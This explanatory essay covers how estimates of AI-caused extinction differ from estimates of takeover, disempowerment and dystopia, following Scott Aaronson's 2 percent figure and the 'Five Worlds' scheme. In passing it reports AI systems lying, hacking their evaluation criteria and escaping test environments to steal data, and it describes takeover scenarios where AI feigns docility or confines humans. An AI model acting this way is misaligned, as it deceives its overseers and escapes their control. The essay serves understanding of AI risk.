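# Why low odds of human extinction can go with high odds of other bad outcomes from AI

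## What do extinction, takeover and dystopia mean, and how do their probabilities fit together?

Many researchers, company heads and forecasters have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) ends very badly for humanity. People in the field call this probability p(doom), but they define doom differently. Some mean the death of every human, while others also count futures in which people survive but live permanently under a dictatorship or under AI systems that nobody can switch off. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, distinguishes dying from having a bad future. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still think one of the other futures quite likely, so their p(doom) may be low or high depending on the definition.

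### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply this definition strictly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* A disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. If the survivors could not have children, extinction would occur only when the last of them died.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of the world's people. Forecasting tournaments, in which participants compete to give accurate probabilities, often count an event as one if it kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Humanity recovered from the Black Death, which may have killed a tenth of the people then alive and so comes close to that threshold, and from the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent.

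These events differ from an existential catastrophe because humanity could recover from them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He gives a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as an example of a disaster that doesn't qualify, because its effects would not be permanent in this sense. It would be horrible and might destroy the peoples it persecuted, but he classes it as endurable because humanity as a whole could eventually recover.

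Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is that destruction. Ord names extinction as the most obvious form. Civilisation might also collapse with no prospect of rebuilding, or survive as what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could eventually recover.

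In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world and seems likely to last forever. An observer writing soon afterwards could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, since the regime might still fall. Greaves therefore also considers definitions based on expected value, under which a takeover can count as an existential catastrophe as soon as it makes humanity's prospects bad enough. Under the stricter definition, which requires the disaster to be permanent, anyone estimating the probability of existential catastrophe has to forecast the centuries after the event, which isn't necessary when estimating the probability of extinction. This is one reason to expect people to disagree more about the probability of existential catastrophe.

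Human extinction is always an existential catastrophe if we assume that the end of the species would also end humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki state this usual assumption openly for the scenarios they study. But Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which need not be human. Greaves points out that if other intelligent, sentient beings, such as AI systems, replaced humanity and flourished, the change need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even under the usual assumption, many existential catastrophes would leave people alive.

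### Outcomes that concern power

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, gain effectively all power. This definition doesn't specify how many people die, so humanity may or may not survive a takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the basic reason for concern, which is that AI systems with goals that conflict with human interests may prefer a world in which they are fully in control.

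The related phrase "loss of control" is ambiguous in the same way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's description of AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *Playbook* points out that, read literally, those words also fit a world where nobody is left to regain control. It therefore uses a separate term, "strict" loss of control, for harm that no later action could repair, with extinction as the main case.

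Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose, for good, the ability to steer their future. A takeover that spared people would cause this, and a slower process without any seizure of power might too. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a process in which people and institutions hand over decisions to AI one by one, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody can challenge or reverse the results. Humans could keep formal authority throughout, and could even be rich. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition requires that no realistic way to regain that ability remains, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of influence is not enough.

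In a concentration of power, a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, as in Greaves's totalitarian example. The AI may do exactly what its owners want. It is unclear whether this also counts as disempowerment of "humanity", since some humans are still in control, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that their rough measure of human agency does not settle how influence is shared among people. Respondents to a survey question about "humans losing control" might therefore differ on whether to count such a dictatorship.

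Dystopia is the least precise of these terms. It covers any lasting bad society in which people survive, whether humans or AI systems rule it.

Unlike extinction and dystopia, misuse is defined by its cause. It is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as opposed to harm that comes from the AI's own aims. A group that used AI to build a pathogen might kill everyone, and a government that used it for surveillance might create a dictatorship. Adding the risk from misuse to the risk of extinction would therefore count the pathogen case twice.

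| Outcome | Are people alive afterwards? | Who holds power? | When is it an existential catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | No | AI systems, or nobody | Always, unless flourishing successors make up for it |
| Global catastrophe | Usually | Anyone | Only if humanity cannot recover, or dies out |
| AI takeover | Perhaps | Misaligned AI systems | If it lasts and drastically worsens the future |
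| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | AI systems, or institutions that nobody can steer | If the loss drastically curtails humanity's potential |
| Concentration of power | Yes | A small group of people | If it is permanent and the loss is drastic |
| Dystopia | Yes | People or AI systems | If there is no way out and little of value remains |

### One view, several numbers

Suppose someone assigns probabilities to these outcomes by imagining 100 futures they consider equally likely. Humanity goes extinct in 2 of them and suffers some other lasting disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship or a takeover with survivors, in 30. Neither happens in the other 68, though some of those may still include wars and other disasters from which humanity recovers.

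This person's probability of extinction is 2 percent, but their probability of existential catastrophe is 32 percent, because the 2 extinctions and the 30 other disasters all count as existential catastrophes. If a newspaper reported their p(doom) as 2 percent, they would sound fairly relaxed, but if it reported 32 percent, they would sound alarmed.

News coverage sometimes confuses existential catastrophe with extinction. Ord's book puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at 1 in 6. Phys.org ran an article about that estimate under the headline *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, although its opening lines use Ord's broader term. Because that term includes extinction along with other outcomes, Ord's figure for extinction alone can be no higher than 1 in 6.

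It has to be so because a part cannot be likelier than the whole. If every case of A is also a case of B, then:

P(A) ≤ P(B)

Here P(A) means the probability of A. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe as a whole. The same rule applies to time horizons, the periods that probabilities cover. Extinction by 2040 would also count as extinction by 2100, so one person can give a much lower figure for the earlier date without contradiction. The rule also applies to death tolls, since any event that kills everyone also kills more than half of humanity.

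Addition needs more care. The 2 and the 30 in the example add up to 32 because no future belongs to both groups. Overlapping events cannot simply be added, because the sum counts the shared cases twice. The correct formula takes them out once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates this with a die. The chance of rolling an odd number is 3/6, and so is the chance of rolling a number below 4. Adding these gives 6/6, or certainty, which is wrong because a 4 or a 6 meets neither condition. The sum counts 1 and 3 twice because they meet both conditions. Subtracting their 2/6 gives the correct chance of meeting at least one condition, 4/6.

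Takeover and extinction overlap in the same way. Suppose that misaligned AI takes over in 20 of the 100 imagined futures. Everyone dies in 1 of those 20, and the other 19 are among the 30 lasting disasters with survivors. The second extinction doesn't involve a takeover; perhaps people used AI to make a pathogen. The chance of a takeover or an extinction is then 20 + 2 − 1, or 21 percent. The overlap can be much larger. If someone gives takeover a 50 percent chance and extinction a 45 percent chance, and expects every extinction to come through a takeover, their combined risk is 50 percent, not the 95 percent they would get by adding the two.

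To find the overlap itself, one needs a conditional probability, which is the chance of one event if another happens. The rule is:

P(extinction and takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

In the example, 1 of the 20 takeovers ends in extinction, so the conditional probability of extinction given takeover is 5 percent. Multiplying this by the 20 percent probability of takeover gives a 1 percent probability of extinction through takeover. The pathogen adds another 1 percent, for a total extinction risk of 2 percent.

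The probability of extinction given takeover is 5 percent, but that of takeover given extinction is 50 percent, because a takeover causes one of the two extinctions. The probability of both also can't be found by multiplying the overall probabilities of takeover and extinction. The result, 0.4 percent, would be right only if a takeover did not change the probability of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki give a similar warning about their own endpoints, and add that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or definitions cannot be combined directly.

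### What a personal probability is

The numbers in the example measure how strongly a person believes each outcome will happen, since nobody has observed 100 futures. Philosophers call this a degree of belief, or credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a traditional definition based on bets. Your degree of belief in an event is 2 percent if you think $2 is the fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

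A bet on human extinction is odd because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Some philosophers avoid this problem by asking only what price a person considers fair for the bet, whether or not anyone makes it.

Betting explains why personal opinions about probability should follow the rules of probability. Suppose the person in the example prices extinction at $2 and other lasting disasters at $30, but prices "one or the other" at only $25. An opponent can sell them the two separate tickets for $32 and buy the combined one from them for $25. The payouts cancel if either disaster happens, and no ticket pays if neither does, so the person loses $7 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. They call opinions coherent when they obey the laws of probability, which makes a Dutch book impossible.

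Coherence is a weak test, because someone could put extinction at 2 percent or at 90 percent and be coherent either way. We can test a weather forecaster better by checking whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days for which she gave a 30 percent chance of rain. We can't check forecasts of extinction from AI this way, because it can happen at most once. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. If a coin is tossed only once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 100 percent, whatever the coin's bias, so it tells us almost nothing about the probability of heads.

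Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not act on these probabilities. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past cases for extinction by AI, and no dependable theory from which to calculate its probability. They argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions does not help much, because scoring methods barely penalize exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who are both perfectly informed, except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. It would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which was better under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. A good record therefore cannot show whether a forecaster's 1 or 2 percent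 estimate of extinction should be far smaller.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) replies that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers. Numbers also let people state what would change their minds. In her example, someone puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1 percent chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack came, that person would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand.

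Those three numbers are inconsistent. One percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the attack scenario alone carries ten times the total risk this person gives. Hickman calls the increase tenfold, which suggests that she meant one in 100,000 after the attack, and that would be consistent. The error supports her case for writing numbers down, because nobody could have found it if she had written only "very unlikely".

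Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus when she wrote this, also suggests watching who is right about shorter-run questions, such as the pace of AI progress. That is a fair test of part of the problem, but correctly predicting every recent advance is little evidence that a forecaster can judge whether an AI system that seized power would leave anyone alive.

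## What did Scott Aaronson's 2 percent refer to?

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, known for his work on quantum computing. In 2022 he began working temporarily at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety. He was still there in early 2023, when readers of his blog started to credit him with a p(doom) of 2 percent. He had not given that estimate, though a few weeks later he did forecast a 2 percent chance of a much narrower event. His view of AI has changed a lot since then.

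### A risk he would accept

In *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 post, Aaronson asked whether the world should have large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Part of his answer was curiosity. A far stronger model might one day solve the deepest problems in mathematics or explain what came before the Big Bang, and he wanted to know the answers. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

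The 2 percent is the most risk Aaronson would accept, not his estimate of how large the risk was. One of the first commenters under the post made this distinction and thought the two numbers conflicted. Aaronson would tolerate a 0.02 probability of doom, but the commenter thought nobody could reasonably put the actual probability below about 0.3.

Other readers took the 0.02 itself for his estimate of the risk. If the answers were the only benefit, that would be a reasonable inference, because someone who would accept a risk of at most 2 percent and wants the work to go on presumably thinks the risk is no higher than that. But Aaronson also wanted to see whether AI could help with climate change, war and other dangers that had made him a pessimist long before chatbots.

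Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI, asked Aaronson directly why he believed the probability of doom was only 2 percent. By Aaronson's account, Mowshowitz thought 2 percent was fine or even low as a Faust parameter, meaning the risk of doom Aaronson would accept, and objected only to putting the odds of doom that low.

### The event he put at 2 percent

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, from March 2023, Aaronson pointed out that he had never offered the 2 percent as a forecast. He then forecast a probability of around 2 percent that the race to build generative AI, which he dates from around 2016 or 2017, would "play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity". He thought the race was about as likely, maybe more likely, to play a central role in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution.

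In the same passage, Aaronson wrote that even before AI, he had assigned a "way higher than 2%" probability to existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, runaway climate change, the collapse of ecosystems or something else. The rise of AI had not lowered that probability. He also expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe, simply because it would be involved in everything people do.

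Two conditions therefore keep the 2 percent low: everyone has to die, and the AI race has to be a central cause. Imagine someone who considers 100 equally likely futures and finds an existential catastrophe in 20 of them, with AI playing at least some part each time. The 20 might divide like this:

| | The AI race is a central cause | AI is involved but not central |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody survives | 2 | 4 |
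| Some people survive | 5 | 9 |

Only the 2 percent comes from Aaronson, and the other numbers illustrate the arithmetic. This person would put the chance of an existential catastrophe with AI as a central cause at 7 percent, and the chance of extinction with AI involved in any way at 6 percent. They would put the chance of an existential catastrophe with AI involved in any way at 20 percent.

Aaronson left the other three boxes blank. Nuclear wars and ecological disasters in which AI plays a minor part might account for most of his larger figure, so the gap between his two numbers could be due almost entirely to a difference in cause. He did not claim in the March post that an AI dictatorship, or a takeover with survivors, is far likelier than extinction. He and the computer scientist Boaz Barak describe bad but survivable AI futures in their *Five Worlds* essay, but he gave no probabilities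 for them in the March post.

There is also no agreed test for a central cause. Aaronson gives the example of the 2016 American election, which Facebook's recommendation algorithm may have helped Donald Trump win. Even if it did, most people would not call the algorithm the most important factor. Similarly, if a president launched nuclear missiles partly on the advice of an AI system, two forecasters could have predicted the same war and still disagree about whether it belonged in the 2 percent.

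Aaronson also changes which outcome he is discussing before he reaches 2 percent. He begins with existential catastrophe, moves on to the end of civilisation, and imagines the survivors round a fire, arguing about how much AI had to do with it. In the next paragraph he asks about extinction, which would leave no survivors. The campfire scene helps explain why he expects no single cause to stand out, but it gives no reason to think that a disaster caused mainly by AI would or wouldn't leave survivors. Not every collapse of this kind would be existential in Ord's sense either, since the survivors might rebuild.

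### His reasons and the main reply

Aaronson calls the March post an emotional answer to an emotional question, and he warns that any defence of a probability might rest on other made-up numbers. Still, he gives reasons for doubting the scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, has warned about for decades, in which a superhuman AI kills everyone while pursuing some goal of its own. In the standard example, the AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it uses up the whole world, including people, to do so.

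The scenario depends on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Aaronson grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but he doubts that anyone would end up building one without some effort to separate intelligence from goals. He says he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a play on the right angle at which orthogonal lines meet.

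Aaronson's evidence is mostly about humans. Education has made people better at getting what they want, and he thinks it has also improved what they want, for instance by helping to end slavery. He treats the Second World War as a giant test of the thesis, in which the more moral side won partly because it attracted the better scientists. The wartime case is weak because, as one commenter pointed out, the Red Army did most of the fighting against Nazi Germany, on behalf of a regime that purged its intellectuals. Aaronson himself says the world would have been better off not teaching A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist, how to make bombs.

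Yudkowsky replied in the comments that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and much of their culture. Learning may push people towards similar values because they start out so similar. Yudkowsky argued that a paperclip maximiser could also examine its own goals, but that such reflection doesn't always lead to the same values. If the maximiser approved of its love of paperclips, it would have no reason to change.

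Aaronson then narrowed his claim to the minds people are likely to build. He expected these to resemble GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, which learn what they ought to do along with how the world works. This is a better argument than the one from history, because a system trained on human writing doesn't start from an arbitrary point. But a con man can understand what his victims value without caring about it, so the main question is whether training makes an AI care about human values or only teaches it what they are. The exchange doesn't settle this.

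Even if Aaronson is right, his doubts don't lead to a figure of 2 percent. One commenter asked why he trusted analogies with humans if he thought so little could be learned by reflection alone. Aaronson answered that he was far from confident. The analogies had only lowered his probability that AI destroys the world until he could no longer tell how it compared with the probability that AI saves it. The commenter then asked how such a rough guide could make anyone 98 percent sure. Elsewhere in the thread, Aaronson said he was not 99 percent confident that the doom scenario wouldn't happen in his or his children's lifetimes. That implies a probability above 1 percent, so 2 percent is only just consistent with it.

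His other main reason was that AI might remain a set of tools, no more able to plot against humanity than Windows 11. AI safety would then matter in the way aviation safety does. But people can do great harm with a tool, and Aaronson said in the same comments that, for the near future, he worried much more about terrible people misusing AI than about an AI with terrible intentions. If AI stays a tool, some of the danger shifts from the AI's aims to its users' aims, but the total danger may not fall.

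A commenter argued that the stronger Aaronson's case against orthogonality is for humans, the more he should worry about misuse. If clever people do tend to be more moral, AI would give their abilities to everyone else without the morals that usually come with them.

Aaronson gave another reason for relative calm in an April 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the alignment podcast *AXRP*. He expected AI's ability to deceive to grow gradually and visibly, so people would have time to learn from clumsy attempts before they faced good ones. When someone asked GPT for a sorting program that treated the number five differently without a reader of the code noticing, it wrote a condition named "not five". Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's attempt at deception. He agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity sounded doomed if AI instead jumped in one step from harmless chatbots to machines that hide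 their plans and then kill everyone within seconds.

Aaronson told Filan that he found the gradual path both more plausible and more productive to work on. Being productive to work on doesn't make a scenario more likely, so only the first counts as a reason. He supported it by pointing out that GPT's mathematics had improved step by step, with mistakes much like those he had marked in a thousand exams. This is some evidence about skills in general, but it is weaker evidence about deception, because a system that deceives well will leave fewer visible mistakes.

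Later in 2023, in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, a reader of Aaronson's dismissed AI doom as a scenario with no evidence behind it. Aaronson replied that AI can wipe out humanity at most once, so the lack of a precedent calls for "radical uncertainty" and urgent research. This is hard to reconcile with a figure as low as 2 percent, because someone who is radically uncertain about an event has little ground for giving it such low odds.

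### What he has said since

The number soon circulated without its conditions. Before the end of March 2023, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed Aaronson simply as saying 2 percent.

By December, Aaronson was describing the event more narrowly than in his March post. In *On being wrong about AI*, he recalled having given about 2 percent to the classic paperclip-maximiser type of scenario. That would exclude a case in which terrorists used a language model to design a pathogen that killed everyone, since no AI would have pursued a strange goal of its own. The March wording would include it because the generative AI race would arguably have been a central cause. Aaronson still gave a "much higher" probability to an existential catastrophe in which AI was causally involved in some way.

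He also explained, as a joke, where the 2 percent came from. He had taken the geometric mean of the 50 percent that his friends among the rationalists (the community around Yudkowsky) might consider sane and the 0.1 percent that his other friends might, so that both camps would sneer at him equally. The sum does work:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

Aaronson wrote that his main aim in the March post had been to shake people's confidence that they knew what should count as AI doom, not to give a number. He thought it might be wisest to admit that he was no forecaster and to stop letting people talk him into predictions he would later regret. Similarly, in *Quips are what I've got*, he says he has no belief system for deciding questions such as whether to pause AI.

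Aaronson wrote the December post in response to a mistake he had made in 2009, when he told Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, human-level AI might be thousands of years away. He had thought he was admitting ignorance. He later saw that he had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change, and had treated his ignorance as a reason to guess that things would stay much the same. Someone who gives extinction a low probability only because nobody has proved the danger makes the same mistake.

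In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. Aaronson responded to a draft in a post of the same name. By then AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria used to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had warned they would. Aaronson thought this should move any empirically minded person towards Yudkowsky's view. He was now convinced that governments needed to be more cautious about AI and that citizens should press them if they were not.

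Aaronson was still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. He did not know whether orthogonality held in the sense that matters in practice. He also doubted the part of the book's story where an AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the Earth's surface within hours or days, because he felt there must be practical bottlenecks. This second objection is about whether an AI that wanted everyone dead could kill everyone, rather than about the AI's goals, so it affects the chance that some people would survive. He did not say what the bottlenecks were or give a new probability.

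Aaronson's view changed most a year later. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, posted on 15 September, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptics like him used to ask to be woken up when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the great open problems of mathematics. Both had now happened. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in their lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. He thought the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, had already begun, though very unevenly.

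The escapes are mixed evidence for Aaronson's old arguments. In August he had noted that several AI systems had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers to steal data. So far they had done so to cheat on tests people had set them, not to pursue strange goals of their own. The escapes fit his expectation that trouble would first appear in small, visible forms, but they fit much less well with the picture of AI as a tool that can't plot any more than Windows can. Early warnings also help only if people act on them, and he hoped the world would take this one more seriously than it had taken many earlier ones.

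Aaronson could agree with Yudkowsky about the greatest challenge without agreeing that everyone will die. He wrote in September that there was still enormous uncertainty, and that the rest of people's lives would mostly depend on how well they could direct AI towards human flourishing. He did not repeat the 2 percent or give a new figure. The closest he came to forecasting extinction that summer was saying in August that he doubted this was literally humanity's last year alive.

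## Which bad outcomes short of extinction do Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe?

In April 2023, a month after Aaronson gave his 2 percent estimate, he and Barak sorted possible futures into five extreme cases in *Five Worlds of AI*. In one, AI causes human extinction, and in another, people live on in a society that AI has made much worse. They gave no probabilities and said they weren't trying to, though forecasters later supplied some. In July 2026, Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, published a longer account of bad outcomes, again without percentages.

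### Three questions, five worlds

The essay is modeled on a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to some open mathematical problems. Only one of Impagliazzo's worlds can be real, and which one it is never changes, but Aaronson and Barak point out that the future of AI might mix several of their worlds, fit none, or move from one to another over time.

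Aaronson and Barak distinguish the five worlds by asking whether AI progress stalls and, if it doesn't, whether civilisation continues in a form we would recognise and whether the result is good.

| World | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Progress stalls, and AI disappoints people much as nuclear power did |
| Futurama | Yes | AI tools change life as much as the Industrial Revolution did, mostly for the better |
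| AI-Dystopia | Yes | Equally powerful tools make life markedly worse |
| Singularia | No | AI systems that improve themselves treat people as benevolent gods would |
| Paperclipalypse | No | AI systems that improve themselves cause human extinction |

In AI-Dystopia, AI remains a tool. Governments and companies use it to watch people far more closely, and it destroys huge numbers of jobs while making a tiny elite rich. It also removes an old defence against oppression, the ability of people who receive an order to refuse it or quietly fail to carry it out.

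In Paperclipalypse, AI systems no longer need humans and wipe them out, either out of hostility or as a side effect of indifference. Aaronson and Barak compare this to what happened to the Neanderthals, though in the usual version it happens much faster. The AI systems pretend to be docile tools until they are ready, so the world looks like the Futurama scenario until shortly before everyone dies. There may be no smaller disaster beforehand to warn people.

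AI-Dystopia, as described, need not be permanent. A surveillance state that fell after thirty years would fit the description but would not be an existential catastrophe. Someone may therefore consider AI-Dystopia much more likely than a permanent disaster with survivors.

Aaronson and Barak say that some people might call a future AI-Dystopia while others call the same future Futurama, just as people now disagree about whether modern technology has mainly relieved poverty or entrenched inequality. One commenter described two kinds of AI-Dystopia. He thought the left feared one in which fake news and faked videos destroy trust in institutions until democracies can no longer act, and the right feared one in which governments use AI to monitor and censor their citizens. Aaronson agreed that AI-Dystopia was the most politically loaded of the five worlds. He suspected that people who fear it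 usually think the wrong people already have too much power and that AI would give them more.

### People who survive a takeover

In AI-Dystopia people are in charge and survive, while in Paperclipalypse neither is true. This leaves out a future in which misaligned AI systems take over but keep people alive, and one in which people use AI as a tool to make a pathogen that kills everyone. Under the three questions, both would count as Paperclipalypse, because civilisation would not recognisably continue and the result would be bad. But neither fits the written description of Paperclipalypse, because humans don't go extinct in the takeover and no AI has aims of its own in the pathogen case.

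Readers quickly noticed the gap. A commenter named Christopher proposed a world called Suffocalypse, where researchers get AI to care enough about humans to keep them alive but not enough to treat them well. The AI might keep them drugged in tiny cages or make them fight in a boxing ring forever. He also described an "Automatic-Dystopia," in which a dictator builds a fully automated police state that keeps running after he dies without a successor. Nobody benefits from it, and the AI running it has no ambitions, but it would still permanently disempower people if nobody could switch it off.

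Aaronson told a different reader that the worlds were points on a continuum and that a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia was effectively Paperclipalypse. The reader accepted this only from the viewpoint of people without power, and argued that the two would take completely different measures to prevent. Aaronson's answer makes sense as a comparison of how bad the two worlds are. But it complicates probability estimates, because someone who counts extreme dystopias as Paperclipalypse can give that world a high probability while thinking extinction very unlikely.

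The worlds also leave out futures that change life enormously without being clearly good or bad. One reader noticed this gap when he charted the worlds by the amount and value of change, and he thought such a future might be the most likely of all. Aaronson later described one in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a 2024 talk. In it, AI far surpasses humans but never threatens them the way humans have threatened chimpanzees. Life might change as much as it has over the last 20,000 years, in ways that are incredibly good, incredibly bad, or both, depending on whom you ask.

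### The argument over Paperclipalypse

Aaronson and Barak wrote that typical versions of the essay's extinction world involve an AI with a strong but oddly specific goal, such as making paperclips. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the goal needn't be single or simple. Training might produce an AI with thousands of small desires, nine-tenths of them easy to satisfy. If the other tenth required using up all the nearby galaxies, the best future the AI could achieve, by its own standards, would probably include no happy humans.

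Barak answered that the essay had presented the specific goal as the usual depiction, not as a requirement, and that having a thousand strong goals is little different from having one. He disagreed mainly about why an AI would have such goals at all. He argued that most people would recoil from any project that used up even the Earth's resources, and that humanity has slowly learned to protect other species. Barak expected AI systems to have a similar reason for caution. However intelligent they were, they couldn't see far into the future, so it would be rash to destroy a form of life that might prove useful. He asked another commenter whether humans would destroy *Homo erectus* if they found it still living on a small island.

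If the argument from usefulness is right, an AI has some reason to preserve humans but little reason to leave them free. A commenter named Paul said an AI could keep its options open with a small zoo or a bank of human DNA. Free humans might build a rival AI, so an AI with almost any goal would do better to confine them. If Barak and Paul are both right, the likely result of a takeover is a few survivors with no power, the case the five worlds leave out. Keeping only the DNA would still mean extinction, though the AI could reverse it.

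Barak also gave a reason for the missing probabilities. He wrote that one can invent any number of stories in which AI systems do or don't kill everyone, but there is "really no space of probabilities here". Aaronson gave a similar answer to a reader who thought that, without a lot of work on alignment, Paperclipalypse was far more likely than Singularia. He again suggested that the AI people build won't be a mind drawn at random, but concluded only that nobody knows the odds.

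Another critic, Daniel Paleka, objected that sorting futures by outcome, as the five worlds do, hides how those futures come about. He argued that two worlds that differ in a single decision by one person could end up in different categories, so knowing the categories doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Futurama and AI-Dystopia support his point, since Aaronson and Barak say the two share nearly the same technology. Comparing the odds of extinction with the odds of a dictatorship does require sorting by outcome. But estimating either probability requires some idea of the causes, which the essay covers in less detail.

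Aaronson and Barak draw conclusions about regulation from the scheme, so Paleka went too far in saying that it gives no guidance. To avoid AI-Dystopia, they favour antitrust rules and open science, which spread AI widely and keep power from concentrating in a few companies or governments. Another commenter replied that if Paperclipalypse is the real danger, those policies would be among the worst, since they would put many developers in a close race with little time for safety. Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about the future can justify opposite rules.

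The essay suggests another reason to focus on outcomes milder than extinction. If superhuman AI is going to kill everyone, ordinary regulation could delay that by only a few years, so policymakers may do more good by working on other problems. This argument applies however likely extinction is, so it gives no reason to think extinction improbable.

### What forecasters made of the scheme

In a comment on the essay, someone from Metaculus suggested that Aaronson, Barak and a third judge eventually vote on which world had come about. Aaronson declined, and Barak joked that he doubted Metaculus would survive if civilisation did not continue. Metaculus still opened a question, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which is due to resolve on 1 January 2050.

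Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, has two similar markets, both due to close in 2150. Its moderators will decide the result of Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, while the creator of Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* plans to judge that one personally. The forecasts, in percent, have varied a lot:

| Forecast | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
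| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 11.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 20 | 16.5 |
| Manifold, moderators' market, April 2025 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 43 | 7 |
| Manifold, moderators' market, December 2025 | 10 | 36 | 9 | 38 | 7 |
| Manifold, creator's market, September 2024 | 5 | 18 | 31 | 23 | 22 |
| Manifold, creator's market, January 2025 | 20 | 22 | 9 | 33 | 16 |
| Manifold, creator's market, May 2025 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 19 | 30 |

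On Metaculus, 230 forecasters rated AI-Dystopia about one and a half times as likely as Paperclipalypse. The figures changed little over the following months. By November 2025 they were 24.4 percent for AI-Dystopia, 30.6 percent for Futurama and 19 percent for Singularia, which left 26 percent for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together.

In the creator's market on Manifold, by contrast, the order reversed. In September 2024, traders gave AI-Dystopia a 31 percent chance and Paperclipalypse 22 percent. Eight months later, they thought Paperclipalypse was more than three times as likely as AI-Dystopia. Only 44 people had traded in the market by the earlier date and 69 by the later one, so a few determined bettors could have moved the price a lot.

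All three forecasts also suffer from weak incentives. Imagine a Metaculus forecaster who honestly believes the July figures and cares only about her score. If Paperclipalypse happens, she will never receive a score, so she loses nothing by giving it a probability of zero. Her best strategy is to spread its 16.5 points over the other four worlds in proportion to their size. Her figure for AI-Dystopia then becomes:

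24.7 / (100 − 16.5) ≈ 29.6 percent

She has raised it by about five points without changing her mind about anything. Metaculus forecasters evidently don't all do this, because the Paperclipalypse forecast is above zero. They seem to be stating their opinions, which is useful to know, but the scoring does little to make those opinions accurate.

A Manifold trader who thinks 7 percent is too high for Paperclipalypse could bet against it, staking 93 units of play money to win 7 more in 2150, a return of roughly 0.06 percent a year. A trader who thinks 7 percent is too low could never collect if humanity did go extinct. When a user asked what the point of such a bet was, another answered that the price might rise in the meantime, so traders can profit by guessing what others will believe. The moderators acknowledge in their market that 2050 and 2150 are both too late for anyone seeking a profit,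 and the creator of the other market calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. That creator also plans to use the market's probabilities as a guide when choosing the winner, so traders who agree with one another may partly decide the result.

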